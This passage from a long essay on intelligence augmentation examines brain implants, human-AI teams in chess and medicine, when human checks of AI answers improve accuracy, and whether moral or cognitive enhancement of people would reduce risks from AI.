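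Simpler signals can already help. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, cites an experiment in which stimulating the brain to produce a sense of touch improved a patient's control of a robotic arm. But he doubts anyone could install a skill such as playing the piano. A pattern copied from a pianist's brain would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles, hearing and past experience, which normally adapt to one another through practice. Stimulation might shorten the practice. Jiang leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas could be written directly into the brain, which would matter more for judgement than the ability to play the piano.

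### Is typing the slow step?

Zheng and Meister find that people produce about 10 bits per second in tasks as different as typing and the video game StarCraft, although the light-sensitive cells of one eye can take in 1.6 billion. This evidence weighs against the bandwidth argument for merging with machines, which assumes that people think much faster than they can type or speak.

Blindfolded Rubik's cube solving offers a way to separate thinking from moving. A competitor studies the cube, then covers their eyes and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2 to the power of 65 possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, then solved the cube in about 7 more seconds. If the hands were much slower than the mind, solving the cube should have taken far longer than memorising it.

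The figure of 10 bits per second is only a rough average. People memorise binary digits at about 5 bits per second and read at 28 to 45. Even 50 bits per second is a tiny fraction of the million that Vinge imagined for the optic nerve.

A person who types 40 words a minute with their thumbs sends about 3.3 bits per second. If they spoke at 160 words a minute, the recommended speed for narrating a presentation, they would send 13. Most people can get this fourfold gain without surgery by dictating. Zheng and Meister therefore suggest that Musk could "just use a telephone", since they predict that his brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second.

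Faster output also helps only while someone is producing output. At his average speed, the Davis participant needed about 580 hours to produce his two million words, or 15 per cent of the time he used the implant. Instant speech would have saved him only those hours. For a consequential decision, output can take close to none of the time. President Kennedy spent days deciding whether to attack Cuba, a choice that could be expressed in one bit.

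Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist quoted by The New York Times (2024), objects that the 10-bit estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk. He says including them would make the rate vastly higher, but he finds the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Jiang points out that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies. People might form plans in their heads faster than their typing or speech has shown, and only experiments can measure how fast.

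Another reply comes from Matt Angle of Paradromics, who has an interest in selling implants with many electrodes. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he compares the problem to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate even though the number itself is very little data. An implant may likewise have to record a great deal to extract a few bits reliably. He adds that people want to see a place for themselves, not just hear it described. Both are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but neither implies that the user would think or decide faster.

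A richer recording could pick up more than the user wants to say. Jiang notes that the brain prepares words and actions that a person then rejects. Software can use these signals to predict what someone is about to choose, which saves some effort. But the person still has to confirm the choice, because otherwise the software might send an angry reply that the user had decided against.

### Adding new processing

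Defenders of merging can accept all this and argue that an interface should take over some of the thinking. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, and people at a party can follow only one conversation. Zheng and Meister regard this restriction as largely unexplained. If extra circuits let a person pursue several lines of thought at once, the slow step would become faster.

This was the purpose of the embryo experiments Vinge proposed. He expected no success in the first years, but thought the animals might eventually have extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities". Pugnet also hopes that interfaces will widen the bandwidth "ultimately of the mind itself". But neither reports an experiment that achieved this. Angle has the more modest hope that, because the brain compresses what the senses take in, engineers might find a place where a little data could produce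 a rich experience.

To test the idea, researchers would have to give the same person the same computer twice, once through an implant and once through a screen and microphone. Otherwise they might credit the implant with what the computer did. Several results would count in favour of new processing:

- With the implant, the person solves unfamiliar problems that they can't solve with the screen.
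- They follow two conversations at once and answer questions about both as well as most people can about one.
- They catch more of the computer's mistakes, which is the ability that someone would need to keep control of a machine part.
- Animals that grow up with added circuits learn tasks that their littermates can't, and lose the ability when researchers switch the circuits off.

### Restoring abilities and exceeding them

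No trial described here has shown that an implant improves people's thinking. The speech systems let patients communicate at less than half of a comfortable narrating speed. The cursor results come closest to exceeding normal ability, since some Neuralink users outscore typical mouse users. But the reported margin is small, the figures are the company's own, and Zheng and Meister list 10 to 12 bits per second as the best performance in laboratory movement tasks. Even a real advantage would let someone click on an option sooner without helping them choose the right one.

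The current trials test implants in people with paralysis, ALS or severe speech problems, for whom communicating at 56 words a minute can mean keeping a job, and don't look for enhancement. A healthy volunteer would face the risks of brain surgery for a way to communicate that is slower than speaking. Seth and his co-author Emma Gordon treat enhancement implants as a separate prospect from medical ones. A company that wanted to sell implants for enhancement would need a different kind of trial, in which healthy users had to outperform people with an ordinary computer.

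## Whether people using AI keep up with AI alone

Most people who use technology to extend their thinking do it with an ordinary computer and an AI model, without surgery. A person with a good AI model usually does better than the same person without one. Keeping pace with AI is harder, because the person and the AI together must do better than the AI alone. Otherwise a company or an army could leave the person out, lose nothing and act faster. Chess offers the longest record of this comparison, since every game has a clear result and people have teamed up with computers since the 1990s.

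### Chess teams

In his 1993 essay, Vinge suggested letting teams of people and computers into chess tournaments. Garry Kasparov tried a similar idea in 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, in a match against Veselin Topalov in which each player used a computer. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that the computers helped both players avoid blunders, so they could concentrate on planning. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because his advantage in calculation no longer counted.

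In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mix of people and machines. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winning team, ZackS, was two American amateurs with three computers, who finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* classed them among the mainly computer-run entrants. Kasparov credited their method, saying they were good at getting the machines to analyse the right positions deeply.

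*Playing Chess With the Devil* (Lipton and Regan, 2015) gives a simple case of how a weak chess player could improve on a program that would easily beat her. Suppose the program plays perfectly except in one position, and Alice, who can't judge positions herself, wants to avoid its mistake. For each move she could make, she has the program play out the rest of the game for both sides. If the move it recommends leads to a loss and another leads to a win, she plays the winning move. Following this rule takes patience but hardly any skill at chess. A program could follow the same rule, though, so this kind of advantage lasts only until somebody automates it.

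The advantage of human-computer teams over chess programs alone was already uncertain in April 2006, at the second freestyle tournament. The winning team relied on the chess computer Hydra, and it is hard to tell how much the people added. The program Rybka, playing unassisted, came third out of about 150 participants, just behind its programmer, who had played with its help. Nickel (2006), in *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament*, reported that the organisers planned slower games next time so that people could contribute more.

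In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Regan also used a later engine to compare the quality of moves in 850 performances by freestyle entrants between 2005 and 2008 with those in 849 by engines alone. The freestyle entrants had 85 of the 100 best scores for agreeing with the move the later engine rated best, but they did slightly worse on two measures of how bad their mistakes were. By 2015, he and Lipton were writing that teams had beaten engines alone "at least until recently".

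People went on contributing for longer in correspondence chess, where they have days to think about each move and may consult any engine. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes one of his earlier wins in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). The engines of the time recommended a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame, but the win was too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate. Such chances almost disappeared after engines based on neural networks arrived. The winner of the fifth championship had twelve more wins than losses, while Edwards had only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error.

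The next final ended in August 2025. According to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025), 126 of the 136 games were drawn, and the other ten had a winner only because one of the players died. These draws don't prove that people had nothing to add. Perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, so there may have been no room left to improve on the engines, whereas science and government have no such limit.

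A simulation suggests another reason why teams stop working. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) paired the chess engine Leela with Maia, a program that imitates strong amateurs. When the two disagreed about a move, a third program, the "manager", chose between them. When the partners were about equally strong, Maia alone scored 40 per cent against a common opponent, Leela alone scored 35, and the team scored between 48 and 54. The best realistic manager had learned from the results of past games which partner to rely on in which positions, though it was not the one with the most chess knowledge.

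As Shoresh and Loewenstein made Leela stronger, the gains from pairing it with a weaker partner shrank, and in the two most unequal teams no realistic manager did better than Leela alone. But a manager that could look up how both partners and the opponent would reply still found many improvements. The weaker partner sometimes had the better move, but managers without that foreknowledge could not tell when.

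After Deep Blue's victory, people using chess engines still played better than the engines alone for roughly a decade in games lasting a few hours, and for about two decades in games lasting months. That period could be much shorter in fields where AI improves faster than chess engines did, or where decisions must be made quickly.

### Experiments outside chess

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and online workers. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the team did better.

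| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks of deciding between options | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks of creating something | +0.19 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was stronger alone. The combination did better on creative tasks, but that gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. The difference between creative and decision tasks probably isn't due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing a document or making a picture involves a lot of routine filling-in, which a person can leave to AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made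 the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer.

These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they don't reflect what AI can do now. The results in the last two rows of the table may still hold, because they depend on whether the person or the AI is better at the task, not on how good either is. If the pattern holds, each time AI overtakes people at some kind of decision, giving a person the final say will start to make results worse instead of better. Showing people the AI's reasons or its confidence made no significant difference. Dividing the work in advance might help more, but only three of the experiments tried it.

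### When a human check helps

A person who checks an AI's answers improves accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose the AI is right in a fraction *a* of cases, and the person corrects a fraction *c* of its errors but replaces a fraction *w* of its right answers with wrong ones. Together they are right in a fraction *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c* of cases, which is higher than the AI's accuracy alone only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*.

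Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two tasks in which the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. People using the AI did worse than that on one task and better on the other. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time by themselves and 69 per cent with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time by themselves and 90 per cent with the AI. In an invented breakdown that matches these totals, people judging 100 hotel reviews might have corrected 6 of the AI's 27 errors and changed 10 of its 73 right answers to wrong ones. With 100 birds, they might have corrected 20 errors and changed 3 right answers to wrong ones.

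Now suppose someone catches half of the AI's errors and overrides one right answer in twenty, and the AI improves:

| AI alone | AI with the check | Share of right answers the person can override before the check does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 82.9% | 18.5% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 94.6% | 0.5% |

The person is as careful in the last row as in the first, but the AI makes far fewer errors for them to catch and gives far more correct answers that they might wrongly change. In practice *c* would probably fall too, because the errors that remain in a very good system are likely to be hard for people to see.

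Accuracy is the right measure only if all mistakes are equally bad. In 1,000 decisions by an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time, this person would prevent 5 of the 10 errors but overturn about 50 right answers. If an error by the AI would start a war and a needless override would cause a day's delay, the check is well worth having. Vasili Arkhipov's refusal to launch a nuclear torpedo was a check of this kind. A person who makes an AI less accurate on average may therefore still be useful for stopping it from acting, provided that doing nothing is safe and the person can recognise at least some of the disasters.

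An organisation could measure both habits by planting known errors in the AI's advice, then counting how many its staff catch and how often they reject correct advice.

### Medicine and research

Doctors and AI do well together when their answers are combined and neither makes the final decision. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than either people or AI models alone. People and AI made systematically different errors, so when one missed the diagnosis, the other often got it right. Adding a person to a group of AI models improved accuracy, as did adding an AI model to a group of people. These results support human participation more than the earlier experiments did, though written cases leave out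 examining a patient and deciding what to ask. The benefit would also shrink if doctors relied on AI so much that they made the same errors.

In research, AI saves the most time on work that somebody then has to check. Macnamara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, comments on a test in which eight language models pulled hundreds of thousands of data points from published studies. Together they took less than an hour, compared with more than 6,500 hours for a person, but their accuracy ranged from high to low depending on what they had to find. If a researcher checked a tenth of the data by redoing the work, that would take 650 hours, or about four months, and reduce the speedup from thousands of times to ten.

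Scientists describe the same shift. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 637 scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. But about 44 per cent said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. About 41 per cent had a longer backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while a quarter had a shorter one.

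Checking also uses up some of the time saved. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46 per cent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of it checking the output. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three quarters. The amount of checking varies by field. A prediction about what a protein does, for example, needs a laboratory test. All the figures are the scientists' own estimates, and the survey recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

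Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request called for more expertise. They may have checked other answers without telling ChatGPT. When looking for a new direction, they often asked it to propose what to investigate, so it influences which questions they choose as well as how they answer them.

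That influence may have a collective downside. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, found that AI raises the impact of the scientists who use it while narrowing what science as a whole studies. The scientists in the Google survey also reported a shift towards safer questions. Each scientist's choice may be sensible, but a society that investigates fewer things is more likely to miss an unexpected danger.

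### Loss of skill

People who check AI need skills that they may lose by using it. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, lists this among the risks of generative AI, and the best-known evidence comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out possible growths. The study covered only examinations that doctors did without the AI. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

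A fall of a fifth within months is striking in doctors who had each done thousands of these examinations. But the study didn't assign patients or doctors at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. It also included only 19 doctors, and it can't show whether the loss would last or whether patients were worse off overall, since the extra growths found with AI may outnumber those doctors miss when it is switched off. The study does suggest that doctors used to the AI would catch fewer of the growths it overlooks, which would lower *c* in the worked example.

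Chess players seem to have had the opposite experience. Kasparov wrote in 2010 that home computers had given children a top-level opponent to practise against, even in countries with few coaches. Bobby Fischer's 1958 record as the youngest grandmaster stood until 1991, but players then broke it twenty times in less than two decades. Databases of games also helped, so engines don't explain all of the improvement. Unlike the doctors, chess players also have to win tournament games without the machine, which gives them a reason to learn. Even so, the engines improved faster. By 2015, programs on laptops had ratings well above 3,100, while the best human players struggled to reach 2,900.

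### Output and understanding

Erler and Müller (2023), in *AI as IA*, point out that a calculator gives people the right answer to a long multiplication without making them better at mathematics. AI can likewise increase the amount and quality of the work people produce without improving their understanding, meaning what they can explain, predict and correct for themselves.

People can rely on results they don't fully understand when there is a reliable test of success. ZackS could beat grandmasters without understanding chess as well as they did, because the rules determine who has won. A mathematician can accept a computer-checked proof without following every step. At Anthropic, AI does 26 per cent of research and development with only high-level supervision, which is easiest to defend where such tests exist.

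Important political decisions rarely come with a test like that. Suppose a minister asks an AI model whether to close an old nuclear power station and gets an excellent fifty-page report a minute later. The recommendation might depend on how the model weighed a small chance of an accident against higher electricity bills for millions of people. A minister who doesn't understand the argument can't notice that judgement or disagree with it. The report improves the government's ability to decide only if somebody can judge its recommendation.

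AI might also help people understand their decisions. Erler and Müller describe a proposal for an AI that would act like Socrates, asking questions that make its user think harder instead of recommending what to do. This would be slower than accepting a recommendation, and people in a hurry might not use it. To test whether it worked, researchers could take the AI away, change one of the facts, and see whether the user could tell if the decision should change.

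## Whether more intelligent people would be wiser

Better tools, drugs or genes might make people much better at solving problems without changing what they want. Supporters of intelligence augmentation hope that more intelligent people would also have better judgement, while critics fear that wisdom would fall even further behind technology.

### The case against making people cleverer

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that making people cleverer would add to the danger from technology unless people also became morally better. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their argument before attacking it. In outline:

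1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress gives small groups, and even individuals, the means to harm millions of people. Cognitive enhancement would speed this up.
3. In a population of billions, a few people are bound to want to use those means.
4. Nobody can yet improve people's morals enough to prevent this, and nobody is likely to manage it soon.
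5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement makes it more so until somebody finds a way to improve morals.

The danger grows as more people become able to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million wants to cause one, one in a million is able to, and the two traits are unrelated. Among eight billion people, the expected number with both is 0.008. If greater intelligence and better technology made one person in ten thousand able to do it, the expected number would rise to 0.8. Moral enhancement would have to make willing people a hundred times rarer to offset that increase. A perfect treatment that reached nine people in ten would make them only ten times rarer, and would achieve less if dangerous people avoided it. Persson and Savulescu therefore thought that moral enhancement should be compulsory if it was ever safe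 and effective. Russell's worry about who would choose to use such treatments also applies here.

The first step caused the longest dispute. Persson and Savulescu cited the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, in which one man killed 32 people within minutes, and said it is almost never possible to save that many lives so quickly. Harris called this claim "manifestly absurd". In December 2009 a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, overpowered a man who was trying to blow up an aeroplane with 290 people on board.

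Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that chances to save many people are rare. Almost any driver could plough into a crowd today, but few will ever be in a position to save as many people. They add that removing any one of the countless conditions a life depends on is enough to end it, whereas a rescuer secures only one of them. It took the World Health Organization ten years and the cooperation of every country to eradicate smallpox, while terrorists who released the virus in major airports could start a global epidemic much faster.

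Persson and Savulescu are right about the opportunities open to one person on an ordinary day. But the total harm and good also depend on how many people take each kind of opportunity. Far more people work in medicine and public safety than plan massacres, and enhancement would make them more capable too. Harris adds that many disasters come from incompetence, which better reasoning might reduce even if better motives did not. Persson and Savulescu accept this but say moral improvement is still necessary, even if it isn't enough.

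Harris also objects that delaying cognitive enhancement would lose lives that faster science could save. Fenton points out in *The perils of failing to enhance* that methods of moral enhancement would themselves have to come from scientific progress. Persson and Savulescu deny that they ever asked for a delay. They want some of the research that cognitive enhancement speeds up to go into improving morals. Their proposal is much closer to differential progress than to a ban, and it still requires a method of improving morals that works.

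### What moral enhancement would be

In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) defines a moral enhancement as a change that will probably give someone morally better motives. He suggests weakening emotions that interfere with good motives, such as an aversion to certain racial groups or an impulse towards violence. Persson and Savulescu would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

Harris thinks upbringing, education and reasoning are still the best ways to make people behave better. Racial prejudice, for example, rests largely on false beliefs, which evidence can correct. He credits education, public disapproval and the law with greatly reducing racism over the past century. On this view, anything that improves people's reasoning will tend to improve their behaviour too.

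Persson and Savulescu agree that knowledge helps, but reply that people often know what is right and don't do it, as Harris himself admits. They suspect that opposition to racism is often a façade, and that xenophobia returns when resources become scarce. They give Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s as examples of how violent it can become. Better reasoning might not help someone whose problem is motivation, and could even help them find excuses.

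The evidence for any biological method is thin. In Harris and Savulescu (2015), *A Debate about Moral Enhancement*, the transcript of a public event in Belgrade, Savulescu offers these examples:

- Propranolol, a drug for high blood pressure, reduced subconscious racism in a study by one of his doctoral students.
- Ritalin helps children with attention deficit disorder to control their impulses, which can make them less violent.
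- Drugs that suppress the sex drive, which he calls a crude form of moral enhancement, are available to some sex offenders in return for earlier parole.

None of these makes a person more just or more far-sighted in general, and neither does electrical or magnetic stimulation of the brain from outside the skull. According to *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, such stimulation is more likely to change some kinds of moral decision than to improve them all. Persson and Savulescu point out that identical twins resemble each other in altruism and in their sense of justice, which suggests that both have a biological basis. But drugs cannot change every trait that has a biological basis; none makes an adult taller, for example. Persson and Savulescu concede that it may take too long to find techniques that work.

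Harris worries that drugs meant to improve people's motives would strengthen the wrong feelings. More empathy might make people more ready to help someone who falls down in front of them, but less aware of distant strangers in greater need. In an AI company, a drug that made managers kinder to their colleagues might make them less willing to cancel a dangerous project that those colleagues had spent years on. He also fears that people would lose the freedom to do wrong, and he sees no virtue in doing right without it. Persson and Savulescu answer that people with better motives would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do now, and that nobody thinks those people lack freedom.

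Ritalin shows how hard it is to separate cognitive from moral enhancement. Savulescu counts it as partly a moral enhancer because it improves self-control, while Harris values it more as a cognitive enhancer that helps children learn. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) argues that anyone who aims at one must partly aim at the other. Persson and Savulescu agree in a later reply to Harris, *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), that effective moral enhancement presupposes moral reasoning. Their remaining disagreement with Harris is about whether reasoning is enough.

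### The reversal test

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suspect that many objections to raising intelligence come from a preference for things as they are. In one experiment they cite, researchers gave each student a mug or a bar of chocolate at random, then let them swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had.

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a check for this bias. Their test is to ask anyone who thinks raising intelligence would be bad whether lowering it would be good. Most people say no, so they have to believe that the present level is better than any slightly higher or lower one. Few possible levels could have this property, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present one did. The test doesn't prove that more intelligence would be better, but objectors have to explain the coincidence.

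Bostrom and Ord argue that evolution need not have found the best level of intelligence, because it favoured whatever helped people to reproduce in a very different environment. Raising intelligence might be disruptive, for example because schools would need new curricula, but they think the disruption would happen only once, while the benefits would last.

They illustrate this with a story about a poisoned water supply. The poison makes everyone slightly less intelligent, so people take a permanent treatment that exactly offsets the loss. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and everyone is about to become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this, although someone who thinks the original level of intelligence was best seems to have a reason to.

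A better answer to the test comes from an example in the second of Benson-Tilsen's two essays on enhancement. It would be disastrous if a three-year-old suddenly had an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. It would also be bad for the child to become much weaker. It is no coincidence that both changes would be bad, because a child's strength and self-control normally grow together. Persson and Savulescu could argue the same about intelligence and morality. But they also believe that people's power has already outgrown their morals, so they can't easily claim that the present balance is a good one.

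The test is harder to apply to AI than it looks. If the average IQ fell by five points and the spread stayed the same, only about a third as many people would score above 145. AI would probably arrive later, since it depends on very able researchers. But there would also be fewer people able to make it safe, and perhaps more mistakes with nuclear weapons. Someone who thinks the delay would matter most can say that lower intelligence would reduce the risk from AI, and so pass the test without bias, though few would recommend lowering intelligence as a policy.

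### Benson-Tilsen's two lists

In 2025, Benson-Tilsen, who hopes for people with abilities equivalent to an IQ of 205, examined how his proposal for human intelligence amplification (HIA) would affect the risk that AI kills everyone. *HIA and X-risk part 1* explains why it would probably reduce that risk, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists reasons why it might increase it. He considers gains of 30 to 50 IQ points, open to everyone, and assumes that AI with general human abilities will be fatal unless researchers first solve the very difficult problem of making it safe. Readers who think the danger is smaller can still use his reasons to consider whether enhancement would raise or lower it.

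His main reason for optimism starts from the same premise as Persson and Savulescu's argument. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, he says, but only someone who understands surgery can make the patient better. Doing good takes more ideas than doing harm, so extra intelligence should help people more with good than with harm. This matters most when a first mistake would be fatal, because people then have to rely on foresight instead of trial and error.

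The two sides draw opposite conclusions from this premise because they have different dangers in mind. If the means of destruction already exist and are easy to use, more intelligence does little to make them worse and may greatly improve the defence against them. But if the dangerous technology still has to be invented, more intelligent people may invent it sooner. Superhuman AI has yet to be invented, and on Benson-Tilsen's own assumptions it is the most dangerous technology of all.

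He has other reasons for optimism. If millions of geniuses were curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on AI. The leaders of AI companies don't want to die, so if they were cleverer they might see the danger and stop. Researchers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who were plainly cleverer and better informed than they were. He also thinks wisdom is partly a difficult mental task, which more intelligence would help with.

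The second essay contains more than a dozen reasons for concern. Benson-Tilsen says that he doesn't believe all of them as stated, though some give him pause. These bear most directly on who would build AI and who would restrain it:

- Theoretical AI research depends on difficult ideas, so extra intelligence would speed it up more than most other work. It needs little equipment, which makes it hard to regulate.
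- Companies that train the largest models offer money and status, and would probably recruit enhanced people. Many able people have joined them despite prominent warnings.
- Safety research would benefit less. It has fewer useful experiments to run, is harder to divide among many people, and depends more on patience, humility and other qualities only loosely related to IQ.
- Regulation depends on explaining, persuading and negotiating. These take time, and most of the people who need persuading would not be enhanced.
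- A bitter political conflict over enhancement could distract governments from AI or stop them from cooperating.
- People who choose enhancement for themselves or their children may be unusually ready to ignore warnings. Those who grow up far cleverer than everyone around them may become overconfident.
- Parents, teachers and regulators would have no experience of such people, and might be worse at passing on values to them or noticing when they were wrong.

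Much depends on how far safety research would lag behind AI development. Suppose that, at the ordinary pace, dangerous AI is 20 years away and a way of making it safe is 30 years away. Society would need a ten-year pause in AI development. If enhanced researchers doubled the pace of both, the times would fall to 10 and 15 years and a five-year pause would be enough, though governments would have only ten years to arrange it. But if they doubled the pace of AI development and sped up safety research by only a quarter, the pause would have to last 14 years. In this example, if the pace of AI development doubles, enhancement shortens the pause only if it makes safety research more than one and a half times as fast.

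One reader of the second essay pointed out that almost none of the millions of people with an IQ above 145 work on the risk from AI. If intelligence made people good at setting priorities, the reader argued, more of them would. This is evidence only for someone who already agrees that AI is among the most urgent problems, and many intelligent people have considered the question and disagree. Benson-Tilsen tentatively answers that setting priorities well requires both high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified, so more intelligence would still help people who have those traits. But if those traits are equally common at every level of intelligence, a policy that tripled the number of geniuses would also triple the number of unwise geniuses.

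### Intelligence and cooperation in experiments

No test of wisdom is as well established as IQ tests are for intelligence. But researchers can measure one part of wisdom, the ability to cooperate for everyone's benefit, and compare it between groups of higher and lower intelligence.

Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos used a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each earns 48 units, and if neither does, each earns 25. If only one cooperates, that player earns 12 and the other 50. After each round there is a 75 per cent chance that the same pair will play another, so on average three more rounds follow. A player who betrays a cooperating partner gains 2 units in that round. If the partner then refuses to cooperate again, the betrayer earns 23 fewer units in each later round, an average total of 69 fewer.

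Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2014) reported in *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that groups of higher and lower intelligence cooperated about equally often at first. With practice, the more intelligent groups reached almost full cooperation, while cooperation declined in the others.

*Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) reports a later experiment, with 214 people in Heidelberg, that added mixed groups. Everyone took a test of 36 visual puzzles. The researchers then put 108 people into separate groups of higher scorers (IQs of about 102 to 127) and lower scorers (about 76 to 106), and the other 106 into mixed groups. They told nobody how the groups were chosen. Over roughly the first 20 games, the high-scoring groups cooperated about 10 per cent more often than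 the mixed groups, and the low-scoring groups about 22 per cent less often. After that, the high-scoring and mixed groups no longer differed significantly, but the low-scoring groups still cooperated less.

These results support Harris more than Persson and Savulescu. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016), a longer version of the first study, also compared groups that differed in agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust. Agreeableness made people more cooperative only for a time, whereas the effect of intelligence lasted. Intelligence had a strong effect in games where players had to give up a small gain now to avoid a larger loss later, which is similar to the choice facing companies that are tempted to race.

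The researchers think that more intelligent players made fewer mistakes in carrying out their strategies. A player might intend to cooperate as long as the partner does, but then lose track and take the quick gain. Avoiding such mistakes is a useful kind of self-control, but it has little to do with caring about other people. Players gained by cooperating in this game and could not harm anyone outside it, whereas two companies that cooperate to fix prices harm their customers.

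A race to build superhuman AI also differs from the game because one disaster could end it. If players know they are in the last round, betrayal earns more whatever the other player does. Intelligent people don't always follow that logic. In a one-off game of trust that Proto and colleagues discuss, players with higher IQs first gave a stranger more money than self-interest would predict. When returning money, they were more generous to partners who had trusted them and less generous to those who had not.

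### People far beyond the normal range

The highest IQ in the Heidelberg experiment was about 127, and Benson-Tilsen's target is 78 points higher. Nobody knows whether a pattern found among students continues that far. It can't continue much further in this game, because the high-scoring groups already cooperated almost fully and made few mistakes. More intelligence might still help in negotiations so complicated that even very able people can't keep track of them.

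Bostrom and Ord also note that the reversal test is less conclusive when the proposed change is very large, as it is here. It may be an unlikely coincidence that 100 is a better average IQ than 99 or 101, but it is less surprising if the best average lies somewhere between 100 and 200. They reply to fears of the unknown that the surprises could also be good, since our apelike ancestors could not have foreseen music or medicine. That is a fair reason to expect benefits, and also a reason to proceed in steps, so that people can see how a gain of 10 points turns out before anyone tries 50.

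The experiments also compared people of differing intelligence without raising anyone's. An enhanced child would be raised by parents who chose the procedure, and perhaps in a society that resented it. Either could affect the child's judgement as much as the extra intelligence did.

### From wise people to a wise society

A group can judge much better than its members if they make different mistakes. Suppose 101 people vote on a question and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all copy the same source, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time. Replacing the independent voters with geniuses who are each right 90 per cent of the time, but all wrong on the same occasions, would reduce the majority's accuracy from 98 to 90 per cent.

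Benson-Tilsen similarly worries that the first large group of enhanced people might form a community with shared opinions, check one another's mistakes less, and persuade everyone else to trust them. If they were wrong about AI, there might be nobody left with the confidence to object.

Widespread good judgement doesn't guarantee good decisions. Benson-Tilsen points out that society rewards people for short-term results, so enhanced people would have the same reasons as everyone else to take well-paid jobs in AI. Two companies run by wise people could still race if neither could check on the other. To stop them, someone would have to change the rewards or make checking possible. Cleverer people might design better solutions, but legislatures and rival governments would still have to agree to them.

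### Unequal access

Benson-Tilsen assumes open access partly because he thinks restricted access would be unethical and probably unworkable. He also thinks broad access is safer, because if only a small group had enhanced minds, it could escape the majority's rules or drift away from the majority's values. If everyone had access, the majority would also get better at enforcing its rules.

Enhancement could be worthwhile even if everyone had it, because some benefits do not depend on having an advantage over other people. A cure for cancer is worth just as much to a patient whose neighbours also have it. Some critics claim that universal enhancement would be pointless because nobody would gain an advantage, but this is true only of competitive goods, such as places at a famous university.

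Access would be unequal at first, even if it were open to everyone in principle. Iterated selection would be expensive, and methods that start with an embryo cannot enhance anyone already born. Enhanced people would therefore live for decades among a large majority who could not become like them.

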